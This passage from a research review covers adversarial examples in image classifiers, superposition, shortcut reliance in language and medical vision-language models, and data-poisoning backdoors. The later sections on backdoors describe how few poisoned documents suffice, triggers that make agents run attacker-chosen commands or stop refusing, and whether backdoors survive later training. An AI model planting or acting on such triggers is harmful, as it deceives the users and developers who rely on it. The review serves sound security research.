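For their better-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which the labels look wrong to a person. For each picture, they chose a target class, altered the picture within the usual limit until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and stored the result under the target label. In one version the targets were random. In another, each class's target was the next class on the list, so all the cats were labeled "deer" and all the dogs "frog".

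A new network learned from these pictures alone and was then tested on unaltered pictures with correct labels. With random targets, it correctly classified 63.3 percent of the test pictures in CIFAR-10 and 87.9 percent in Restricted ImageNet, which has nine classes of animals. With shifted labels, it correctly classified 43.7 and 64.4 percent. Guessing would give 10 or 11 percent.

The result with shifted labels is more surprising. A person who learned from that training set would label cats "deer" and get every test picture wrong. In the set, every picture labeled "cat" showed a bird with a faint alteration that had made another network output "cat". To recognize real cats, the new network must have learned something from the alterations that also occurs in photographs of cats. If the alterations had exploited only quirks of the other network, the new network would have learned patterns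 that ordinary pictures do not contain.

The result with random targets may have a simpler explanation, because altering an image may leave a faint trace of the target's visible features. Ilyas and colleagues cite an estimate that such traces add only a little accuracy. This explanation is weaker for the version with shifted labels, where the visible features of every picture consistently point to the wrong answer.

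Shared features would also explain why an attack on one network often works on another. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the shifted labels, attacks on the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those labels.

### Attacks that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that other attacks exploit no such features. He trained ten extra networks of the same design as his target, then searched for alterations that pushed the target toward a wrong label while keeping the ten others at the right one. These attacks fooled the target 99.3 percent of the time but carried over to a freshly trained network only 1.7 percent of the time. Ordinary attacks carried over 82.5 percent of the time.

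He also repeated the experiment with shifted labels. A new network trained on pictures made with ordinary attacks classified 33.2 percent of normal pictures correctly, while one trained on pictures made with his own attacks classified only 2.8 percent correctly. The second network learned what a person would have learned, and gave the shifted label to 70.8 percent of the test pictures.

A toy problem shows where such faults can come from. Nakkiran generated pictures that were entirely black or entirely white apart from faint noise, and mislabeled 10 percent of them. With black as −1 and white as 1, a simple rule could still classify the pictures correctly after a change of 0.9 in every pixel. He trained a network on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9 percent of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then fooled it on almost every test picture. The network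 was still robust after a single pass through the data but became fragile as it memorized wrong labels, which is what one would expect from Bubeck and Sellke's law.

Ilyas and colleagues replied to Nakkiran that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do. If such features exist, fixing every fault in a classifier would still leave it open to attack. They added that his result strengthens the evidence for a link between useful features and transfer, because the adversarial examples that did not transfer to other classifiers also did not help train a new one to classify ordinary images.

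They also argued that networks trained on shifted labels learn more from the alterations than from the visible content. The evidence for this is mixed. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with a limit on the total change to each picture, the network gave the correct label to 33.2 percent of the pictures and the shifted label to 27.3 percent, which supports their claim. When he limited the change to each pixel instead, the shifted label was more common, at 40.4 percent against 23.7 percent for the correct one. He used larger alterations and fewer steps than they did, so his figures are not directly comparable with theirs.

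Nakkiran swapped the roles of the labels in the relabelling result to derive an attack on training data. An attacker who could imperceptibly alter every training picture, while leaving all the labels correct, could make the finished classifier confuse classes of the attacker's choice. Using the figures of Ilyas and colleagues, he calculated that the classifier would give the planned wrong label to 43.7 percent of normal pictures. The attacker needs control of the whole training set but doesn't have to alter the pictures the classifier is later used on.

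### A flaw in the definition

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for these features among linear rules that separate trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. Fine-grained patterns were fragile but predicted poorly, and none of the basic patterns was both useful and non-robust. He could construct such features either by adding up many weak, fragile patterns, as in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, or by mixing a useful robust feature with a fragile feature that predicts nothing.

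The definition is too broad because it includes some mixtures of robust and useless features. Suppose a robust feature has a usefulness of 0.9, and an attacker can shift an unrelated, useless feature by 2. Combining them with weights of 0.8 and 0.6 gives a feature with a usefulness of 0.72. The attacker can lower this by 1.2, to −0.48, while changing only the useless part. The mixture therefore counts as a useful non-robust feature, although neither part is both predictive and fragile.

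Ilyas and colleagues replied to Goh that the experiment rules out this explanation. An attack on such a mixture would flip only its useless part. The predictive part would still show a bird, now labeled "cat", so a network trained on such pictures would fail on normal ones. Since their network did well above chance, it must have learned features that were both predictive and fragile. The argument is convincing for the shifted labels, though Goh notes that there is still no definition that separates the two cases.

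*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes the whole exchange as skeptics failing to refute the experiment and ending up replicating and extending it. That is fair to the relabelling result, which Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) obtained again in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, with 62.0 percent accuracy for random targets and 33.4 percent for shifted ones. Replicating the result does not establish how much of a classifier's weakness it explains.

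### Features that help only with labels

A pattern that predicts labels may be useless for anything else. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* with three kinds of learning that do not use labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to recognize that two altered versions of a picture belong together. In masked-image modeling, it learns to fill in hidden patches, and in diffusion, it learns to remove added noise.

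They made filtered training sets using the method of Ilyas and colleagues, trained networks on them in each of these ways, and then trained a simple classifier on what the networks had learned. For each kind of learning, they divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy the same procedure reached with normal pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust features, even though the non-robust features worked well in ordinary training with labels. Attacks transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks that had learned in different ways, even when the networks had the same design.

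Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of learning and not "real" features. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. Training a network to fill in missing patches does not reward it for keeping a faint pattern that happens to predict "cat", so the network could fail to learn the pattern even if it is present in photographs of cats. The experiment does suggest that the training goal determines which fragile features a network learns. However, learning without labels gave little protection, as the networks that filled in patches or removed noise were only slightly more robust than the others.

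Li and colleagues also used AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, to test networks trained on the robust filtered pictures. Networks trained with labels had little robustness, and those trained without labels had almost none. Li and colleagues inferred that fragile features in the data cannot be the only source of the weakness.

### How often attacks exploit each weakness

Crawford and colleagues measured how common the two kinds of attack are. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and recorded how much each alteration changed the copies' average output. A score of 1 means the output changed by as much as it normally differs between pictures of the two classes. A score near 0 means the alteration affected only the attacked network, which they call an *adversarial bug*. The table shows their results for an ordinarily trained network on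 CIFAR-10, with limits on how much each pixel value could change.

| Limit per pixel | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks scoring below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The weakest attacks, which fail on most pictures, mostly exploit bugs. Once an attack is strong enough to fool the network almost every time, most of the successful alterations also change the copies' output. One weakness of the score is that a fault shared by all five networks would count as a feature. But a new network trained on attacks chosen for not affecting the copies learned almost nothing, with 11.3 percent accuracy for random targets and 7.8 percent for shifted ones, so the score seems to track whether an alteration carries predictive patterns.

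Bugs are also easier to remove. Slightly cropping, rotating or recoloring the altered pictures restored the correct label for about 86 percent of the attacks that did not transfer, and for fewer than 5 percent of ordinary attacks. Crawford and colleagues also removed many of the bugs with sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that favors networks whose loss stays low when their weights change slightly. At the smallest limit, the share of attacks scoring below 0.1 fell from 64.3 to 27.8 percent, and accuracy under attack rose from 66.5 to 79.1 percent. But the network remained almost as easy to defeat with a moderately strong attack. At 5/255, accuracy was 0.7 percent with or without the method, and the average alteration needed to change the shared features stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network.

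Their measure also suggests another explanation for the weak robustness that Li and colleagues found. Under attacks limited to 8/255, Crawford and colleagues' network trained on robust filtered pictures was right 2.0 percent of the time, against 61.6 percent for an adversarially trained one. Fewer than 10 percent of the successful attacks on the first network scored below 0.1. The filtered pictures apparently still contained fragile features, and the network learned them again during ordinary training.

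Useful non-robust features also occur in medical images, not only in photographs of animals and vehicles. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment with random targets on five collections of medical images. Networks trained only on the mislabelled pictures reached 59.2 percent accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11 percent, and 81.6 percent on a pneumonia task, where guessing gives 50 percent.

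Networks free to use all features were the most accurate on normal test images, but they performed badly on images with blur, noise or altered contrast. On distorted tissue slides, their accuracy fell to 24.9 percent, compared with 45.8 percent for adversarially trained networks. The pneumonia task was the only exception to this pattern. The images measured only 32 by 32 pixels and the distortions were artificial, so the size of the effect in a hospital is unknown. The experiment still shows that fragile features can help with a narrow professional task, and that relying on them can reduce accuracy on distorted images even without an attack.

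### Robust networks and human categories

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether four adversarially trained classifiers, which had unlearned the non-robust features that people ignore, categorize pictures as people do. They used an image generator to search for pictures on which two classifiers confidently disagreed, for example when one output "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels for a total of 1,008 such pictures.

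On pictures designed to make two classifiers disagree, each of the four classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6 and 51.3 percent of the time. The majority choice of other participants matched them about 86 percent of the time. The design forces the classifiers' average to be about 50 percent, because a person choosing between the two classifiers' labels must agree with exactly one of them. It does not force the four to score alike, yet none did clearly better than the others.

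It is fairer to compare people with 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. Those classifiers agreed with people 67.3 percent of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time. Reznik and colleagues searched for difficult pictures, so the gap may be smaller on everyday photographs. Still, a classifier that resists tiny changes does not necessarily rely on the same features as people.

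### Crowded representations

The experiments with relabelled pictures show that networks learn fragile features, but they don't explain what inside a network makes small changes so effective. One proposed mechanism is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A layer with 20 units has 20 dimensions, so at most 20 features can have directions at right angles to one another. If it stores 100, some directions must overlap, and activating one feature also changes the readings of others, a side effect called *interference*.

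*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review, gives an example with three features in two dimensions. The three directions point 120 degrees apart, so any two overlap by −0.5. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the readings along these directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The network replaces negative readings with 0 and recovers the features exactly. If the first two features are both active at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each active feature appears at half its strength. If all three are equally active, they cancel out, and the network cannot distinguish this input from one with no active features.

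This kind of storage works well when few features are active at once, as on most ordinary inputs, but an attacker can produce combinations that ordinary inputs never contain. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the largest overlap between any two features can't be much smaller than 0.2. Suppose every pair overlaps by that amount, either positively or negatively. Changing one unrelated feature by 0.05 then moves the reading of a target feature by only 0.01. Changing all 99 others by 0.05, each in the direction that raises the target's reading, moves it by 0.99, so the target seems fully active even though the attacker never changed it directly.

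Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied toy networks that compressed 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructed them. They trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was active between 10 and 100 percent of the time. When features were rarer, the networks stored more of them per dimension and became more vulnerable to attack, except for a dip where features settled into pairs with opposite directions. Changing how often features occur also changes the inputs under attack, which confounds the comparison, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the effect rather than create it.

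They also tested the reverse effect. Training the toy networks on a mixture of normal and attacked inputs reduced the number of features stored per dimension. In the pair of networks they examined closely, average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition in ResNet18, a real image classifier, because nobody has a method for directly changing the amount of superposition in such a network. They used *sparse autoencoders*, networks trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of recurring patterns. With the same number of patterns, the autoencoders rebuilt the activity of adversarially trained versions of ResNet18 more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. Attacked pictures also activated about 2.8 times as many patterns as normal ones in the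 network's last stage. Both results fit the theory, but neither shows that reducing superposition would make ResNet18 more robust.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, came closer to changing superposition in realistic networks. They first built small artificial classifiers in which they knew every feature. When a classifier had as many dimensions as classes, it stored the classes at right angles, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. When it had fewer dimensions than classes, attacks succeeded and closely followed the direction predicted from the overlaps between classes. Attacks transferred between separately trained classifiers 5 percent of the time when the input features were independent, and 98 percent of the time when correlations in the data forced the classifiers to arrange their features in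 the same way.

They then trained vision transformers, which apply the transformer design to images, with a narrow layer just before the output. From the overlaps between classes in this layer, they predicted how an attack that makes the model mistake a truck for a car should affect the scores of the other eight classes. In one case, the attack suppressed "horse" and raised "ship". On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer and 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one. In models without the narrow layer, stronger weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, concentrated activity in fewer dimensions and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

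These correlations concern the form of the attacks, not how often they succeed. Shi and colleagues point out that the transformers' accuracy under attack stayed low and roughly the same regardless of the layer's width. Interference can therefore explain which classes an attack disturbs in a crowded network, but widening the layer did not protect these networks. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

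Shi and colleagues are also cautious about the indirect measurements in ResNet18, because an autoencoder may rebuild a robust network's activity more easily for reasons unrelated to superposition. They describe a 2025 study by Bereska and colleagues that instead estimated how many features a network effectively uses. The estimate sometimes rose as networks became more robust, especially when the task was simple and the network had capacity to spare. The link between superposition and vulnerability is well supported in small artificial networks, but how much superposition contributes to vulnerability in ordinary image classifiers remains unknown.

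### What the explanations predict for specialized models

None of these experiments compared a specialized model with the general model it came from, so they do not directly test whether specialization makes models vulnerable to these attacks. However, the explanations make different predictions about this.

If attacks exploit useful features of the data, any network that learns to predict the same labels from the same pictures will tend to acquire the weakness, whether or not it can do anything else. Specialization increases the weakness only if the narrower goal rewards fragile features that broader training would have left unused. The results of Crawford and colleagues suggest that most strong attacks on ordinary classifiers do exploit useful features. Such features also make exploitation easier, because an attacker can practice on a separate network trained on similar data. However, Li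 and Li's theorem shows that a fragile feature can be useful without being necessary.

If attacks exploit bugs, the risk depends on how developers specialize a model. Training for a long time on a small dataset with some wrong labels could create faults like those in Nakkiran's experiment with black and white pictures, while stopping earlier could avoid them. An attacker would need detailed access to the finished model, since these attacks rarely work on a separately trained copy.

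Specializing a model could even make it safer by reducing superposition. A large network that handles only a narrow task may need fewer features than a general network of the same size, so it could represent them with less overlap. Using a much smaller network for the same task would increase the overlap. Gorton and Lewis add that if superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, making a network robust means it can store fewer features.

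## Experiments on shortcuts and planted triggers in language models

Experiments on language models mostly concern larger regularities than the faint patterns in images, because a changed word is usually easier to notice than a slightly altered pixel. A model may rely on the grammar of a question, the length of an answer option or an instruction unrelated to the task. Such regularities can occur in training data by accident, or an attacker who gets documents into the data can plant them.

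### Sentence patterns in place of meaning

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models treat a sentence's sequence of parts of speech as a clue to its topic. For example, "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a name and another verb. If most training questions with this sequence are about geography, a model could learn to answer with a place whenever a question has that sequence, whatever the words mean.

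To create such a link, the researchers took facts from Wikipedia about places, people, organizations and creative works, and gave each kind of fact its own sentence pattern. They then fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 examples. The test questions varied pattern and meaning separately. Some replaced words with synonyms, which preserved both. Others kept the pattern but destroyed the meaning by using antonyms ("Where is Paris undefined?") or random words of the right grammatical type. The rest were paraphrases, which kept the meaning but changed the pattern.

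Each cell in the table gives the models' accuracy first on questions worded in terms of the fact's own subject area, then on those worded in terms of another.

| Wording of the question | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.93, 0.42 | 0.92, 0.51 | 0.94, 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91, 0.40 | 0.91, 0.43 | 0.93, 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.90, 0.41 | 0.90, 0.49 | 0.93, 0.56 |
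| Random words | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.22, 0.27 | 0.13, 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.63 | 0.84, 0.50 |

In the trained area, substituting antonyms had almost no effect on scores, so the models can't have relied much on the sentence's meaning. Using another area's pattern typically lowered scores by 0.4 to 0.5. A model that had simply memorized that Paris goes with France should have given the same answer in either pattern.

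In the study's best-known example, the question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" still got the answer "France". This was not typical, because the models answered only 13 to 24 percent of such random-word questions correctly in the area they were trained on. They mostly kept relying on the pattern when a sentence had the wrong meaning, but this reliance broke down when the sentence had no meaning.

This is good evidence that the models rely on sentence patterns, though some of the "errors" may have been reasonable replies to a vague question. Shaib and colleagues deliberately made every pattern neutral, so that a sentence stated only that two things were related. Paris, for example, is related to many things besides France. When the pattern came from another subject area, a model could no longer tell from the question which kind of answer was wanted.

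The study also gives better evidence than most that training on a narrow dataset with a strong regularity made the models depend on that regularity. The pairing of patterns with subjects was arbitrary, so the models could hardly have learned it before the fine-tuning. The largest model was no safer than the smallest. The study doesn't address how often real fine-tuning data contains regularities this strong.

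Shaib and colleagues tested language models on a public collection of instructions built from fixed templates. On a task of judging the sentiment of short messages, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on questions reworded with synonyms was 0.85 for familiar patterns and 0.48 for unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.36, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.33 on both. The researchers call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because nobody outside the companies knows whether they trained these models on the collection.

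Another problem also affects OLMo-2. A pattern counted as familiar if the model had answered the original wording correctly, and unfamiliar otherwise. A model that is sensitive to wording for any reason would also do better on slight variations of questions it had got right. Part of the gap therefore comes from how the comparison was set up, and the fine-tuning experiment remains the stronger evidence. Sentence patterns also affected whether models refused harmful requests, so the models' reliance on them has some relevance to security.

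### Instructions that have nothing to do with the task

In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) asked whether an irrelevant instruction could steer a model. They used an automated search to find instructions that avoid the task's vocabulary. They tested these on four models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, using seven benchmarks that included arithmetic, medicine and murder mysteries.

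The largest model, Qwen3.5-27B, averaged 73.2 percent with irrelevant instructions. Its best average with a standard prompt, such as a request to reason step by step, was 60.1 percent, and a tool that tailors prompts to each task reached 68.0 percent. For the two smallest models, irrelevant instructions did slightly worse than the best standard prompt. Some of the improvement could come from better-formatted answers, since even the gibberish instructions in a follow-up test kept a few words about the reply's format.

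Seemingly irrelevant instructions could also push a model toward a particular answer. On three multiple-choice tests, they made Qwen3.5-27B choose the first option at least 98.9 percent of the time, more often than a direct order did. The search had built these instructions around themes of coming first, which apparently acted as a hint. On the one test where the researchers tried gibberish, it produced the first option only 56.7 percent of the time, although it raised accuracy there as much as readable instructions did.

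Other results were weaker. Instructions meant to produce prime numbers as answers to arithmetic problems succeeded 14 to 15 percent of the time in all four models. There is no figure for neutral instructions to compare this with, so it could simply be how often the answers to those problems are prime. A direct order worked 65.7 percent of the time in the largest model.

The experiment shows that text unrelated to a question can change a model's answer, but not whether an attacker could exploit this. Batorski and colleagues placed the text where a developer's own instructions normally go, which an outsider usually cannot edit, and their search needed labelled questions to score candidate texts. The results also transferred poorly between models. With one instruction, OLMo-3-7B scored 89.7 percent on arithmetic, but Qwen3.5-0.8B scored only 37.8 percent, compared with 53.2 percent using an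 instruction found for that model. Batorski and colleagues leave attacks on safety training and prompt injection for future work. They also did not compare specialized models with their parent models, so the study cannot show whether specialization causes the effect.

### Medical questions without the picture

Tests of medical AI often pair a picture, such as a skin photograph or an X-ray, with a short case history and several possible answers. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft tested six models with and without the pictures, using questions from the image quizzes of two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. They also selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the picture. The table gives the accuracy of four of the models in percent, first with the picture and then without it.

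| Model | NEJM | JAMA | 175 questions that need the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9, 67.6 | 86.6, 82.9 | 66.3, 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0, 65.0 | 84.8, 74.9 | 67.4, 37.1 |
| o3 | 80.9, 67.0 | 84.8, 82.7 | 61.7, 37.7 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9, 37.3 | 69.9, 68.9 | 46.3, 3.4 |

Guessing would give 20 percent on the 175 questions. GPT-4o scored far lower because it usually declined to answer without the picture, as a careful doctor would.

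These scores are better evidence about the tests than about the models. A high score without pictures means that the text contains enough information to find the answer, or that the model saw the question during training. Neither is necessarily a fault in the model. A case history is legitimate medical evidence, and the clinicians who rated the benchmarks for Gu et al. judged that most *JAMA* questions can be solved from the text.

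On the 175 questions, the clues seem to have come largely from the wrong options. When Gu and colleagues replaced all the wrong options with ones from unrelated questions, GPT-5's accuracy without pictures fell from 37.7 to 20.0 percent. The right answer was still among the options, so a model that had memorized it should still have chosen it.

A model that can answer questions without their pictures may still use the pictures when it has them. Pictures added 29 points to GPT-5's score on the 175 questions. In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the pictures in 40 questions with ones that made a different option correct, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3 to 51.7 percent. They regard this as a sign of brittleness, though they acknowledge that the new pictures may also have been harder to read. However, a model that ignored the pictures would have kept its old answers and got nearly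 all of these questions wrong.

Newer models gave similar results. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two versions of Gemini on six benchmarks, three of them medical. Without pictures or videos, the models kept on average 70 to 80 percent of their normal accuracy. This figure somewhat overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses, and one of the benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions, which are easier to guess.

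The same researchers fine-tuned a small text-only model on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark. On questions it had not seen, it beat every leading multimodal model they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. Because the model could not see the X-rays, optimizing it for the benchmark made it depend entirely on patterns in the wording. The result shows that such patterns are enough to score well on this benchmark, but a model trained with the X-rays might still have learned to use the images.

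Asadi and colleagues also found a fault in the models themselves. When asked about a picture that was never attached, the leading models confidently described its details more than 60 percent of the time on average. The researchers do not claim that models never use images.

To show that models rely on the wording, an experiment must change only the wording. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for 306 questions in which the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others. They edited the options to remove the difference and kept the picture and the right answer the same. Accuracy fell by an average of 6.6 points across 17 model configurations. The models chose the edited wrong options 9.5 points more often and the unedited ones less often, so the questions had not just become harder overall. The edits may have made options more plausible as well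 as longer. The drop is modest, and much smaller than one might expect given that 13 open models reached 54 percent accuracy from text alone.

A second approach is to change only the picture. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked models yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, then swapped in another patient's X-ray for which the correct answer was either the same or the opposite. A model that reads the X-rays should change its answer only when the correct answer changes.

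The models differed sharply in how much their answers depended on the X-rays. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered "yes" to every question. Of the answers it had gotten right, Mistral-Small-4, a general model, changed 15.0 percent when the truth changed and 13.6 percent when it did not, so its changes were unrelated to what the X-ray showed. Gemma-4-26B, another general model, changed 53.6 and 22.3 percent respectively, so it used the X-rays, but not reliably. MedGemma-1.5-4B, a medical model, behaved much like Gemma-4-26B.

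Accuracy alone would not have fully shown whether the models used the X-rays. A medical language model that received no X-rays was right 55.3 percent of the time, more often than LLaVA-Med or Mistral-Small-4. In the attribution results, one medical model ignored the X-rays and the other used them, and the general models were split the same way. The models differ in size and design, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of medical training.

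The evidence for still newer systems is less direct. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 32 real cases chosen to defeat pattern matching. The systems passed 21 percent of the evaluations. Some followed a misleading patient history over an image that contradicted it. But the researchers did not run the same cases without the images or with a different history, so the low scores may reflect poor reading of X-rays as much as reliance on text.

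Further training can reduce models' tendency to answer without evidence. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) traces this tendency partly to training data that never includes a missing or mismatched picture. A narrower round of training made ten base models less dependent on text, cutting the rate at which they answered despite a blank or wrong picture from 45–88 percent to 3–18 percent. The trained models also declined some questions with good pictures.

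None of these medical studies involved an attacker. Anyone who writes the case history or the answer options could presumably influence a model that relies on them, but the experiments did not measure what they could achieve or gain.

### Triggers planted in the training data

The regularities described so far got into the data by accident or because experimenters put them there. An attacker can also add one by *poisoning* the training data, which means inserting documents or examples that teach an unwanted behavior. A *backdoor* is an unwanted behavior that appears only when the input contains a *trigger*, such as a rare phrase. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

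A model with a backdoor relies on a narrow input by design, since the attacker chooses a cue and trains the model to respond to it. How easily an attacker can exploit this depends on how much of the training data they must control. Nakkiran's attack on image classifiers required control of every training image. Earlier work on language models assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 percent, which would be an enormous number of documents for a large model.

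Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on a standard amount of text, about 20 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. These documents were meant to make the models produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

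The researchers measured success by how much the trigger, when added to a prompt, raised the *perplexity* of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. A rise of 50 meant noticeably damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. Although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, this made little difference to the attack's success.

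The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens. The poisoned share of its data was therefore

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0000016 = 0.00016\%$$

or about one token in 620,000. For the smallest model, the same documents made up 0.0035 percent of the standard dataset. If the share had determined success, the attack should have been much weaker on the largest model.

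The result also held at a later stage of training. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on data that taught it to stop refusing requests when a trigger appeared. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

Researchers have not settled why the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the extra clean text they are trained on. The attacker may also benefit because clean documents do not contain the trigger, so training on them may do little to directly undo what the model learned about it.

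### How far the result extends

Producing gibberish is about the simplest behavior an attacker could plant. It requires no understanding of the situation, and a user would notice it at once. Souly and colleagues also made a model switch from English to German, and again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered most. They leave open whether more complex behaviors require more poisoned documents.

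A later study suggests that they do, or at least that 250 documents would have little effect. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The planted behavior was to run a command the attacker chose. Poisoned documents made up 0.1 percent of the training data, or roughly 500,000 documents, which is 2,000 times as many as in the gibberish experiment.

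The attack's success depended heavily on the trigger. With a trigger that occurs naturally in some users' requests, the largest model ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of prompts. With a rare string that the attacker must place in the model's input, it did so on 10.5 percent. When the researchers cut the poisoned data to about 2,500 documents, the rare string still worked on 1.4 percent of prompts, but they trained only one model with that amount. Counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts works is reasonable for an attacker who can try repeatedly, but it makes the backdoor look more reliable than it would be on a single attempt.

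Ordinary evaluation did not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned version of the largest model averaged 58.5 percent on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3 percent for the clean version, and poisoned models almost never ran the command without the trigger.

An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate enough of Wikipedia to affect about 0.27 percent of a typical training collection, which is well over a thousand times the share in their largest experiment. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examined a different route, public discussions on the web, and found that documents poisoned this way shifted models toward the answers the attacker favored. Poisoning training data through web text therefore looks feasible in principle. In both large backdoor experiments,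 however, researchers put the documents straight into the training data, so neither experiment measured how many would survive a company's filtering. Access to fine-tuning data is less well studied, because companies usually collect it privately or through contractors.

### Later training as a remedy

The further training that companies give a model before releasing it might remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that more training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had introduced it. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

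Hu and colleagues found that their triggers survived further training. They fine-tuned their models on clean examples, then trained them on human preferences, and finally used reinforcement learning on computer tasks. In the largest model, the naturally occurring trigger had a success rate of 92.0 percent after the first stage and 92.7 percent after the last.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports contrary evidence. A backdoor planted during fine-tuning made models comply with harmful requests, but clean preference training then deactivated it. That training directly opposed the planted behavior, because it taught models to give harmless answers to the same general kind of request. The clean training in the study by Hu and colleagues may have contradicted their planted behavior less, which would explain the different result, but nobody has tested this.

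Findings on the effect of model size also conflict. In the study of web discussions, fine-tuning on instructions left about 40 percent of the poison's effect in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15 percent in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with final success rates of 13.1, 51.9 and 92.7 percent as their models grew. The two studies planted very different behaviors, a general preference for certain answers in the first and a response to a trigger in the second. All of these models are also tiny compared with current commercial systems, so extending either trend to larger models is risky.

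The backdoor experiments give little support to the idea that specialization makes models depend on narrow inputs. The dependency comes from the poisoned documents, and the largest experiments planted it during general training, before the model was specialized. Fine-tuning gives an attacker a second opportunity to plant a backdoor. If the attack's success depends on the number of bad examples, a specialist's small dataset gives the attacker no great advantage, even though a few bad examples make up a larger share of it. Who supplies the examples and whether anybody checks them matter more than the size of the dataset.

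## Go programs that play above human level and lose to weak opponents

An attacker who cannot tamper with a system's training data can still look for mistakes that ordinary training left in it. Researchers have done this most thoroughly with programs that play the board game Go. The best of these programs only play Go, and they play far better than any human in ordinary games. But since late 2022, researchers have repeatedly beaten them with opponents that lose to amateurs.

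### Groups, rings and self-play

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a board with 19 lines in each direction. Stones of one color that are connected along the lines form a *group*, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called *eyes*, is normally safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

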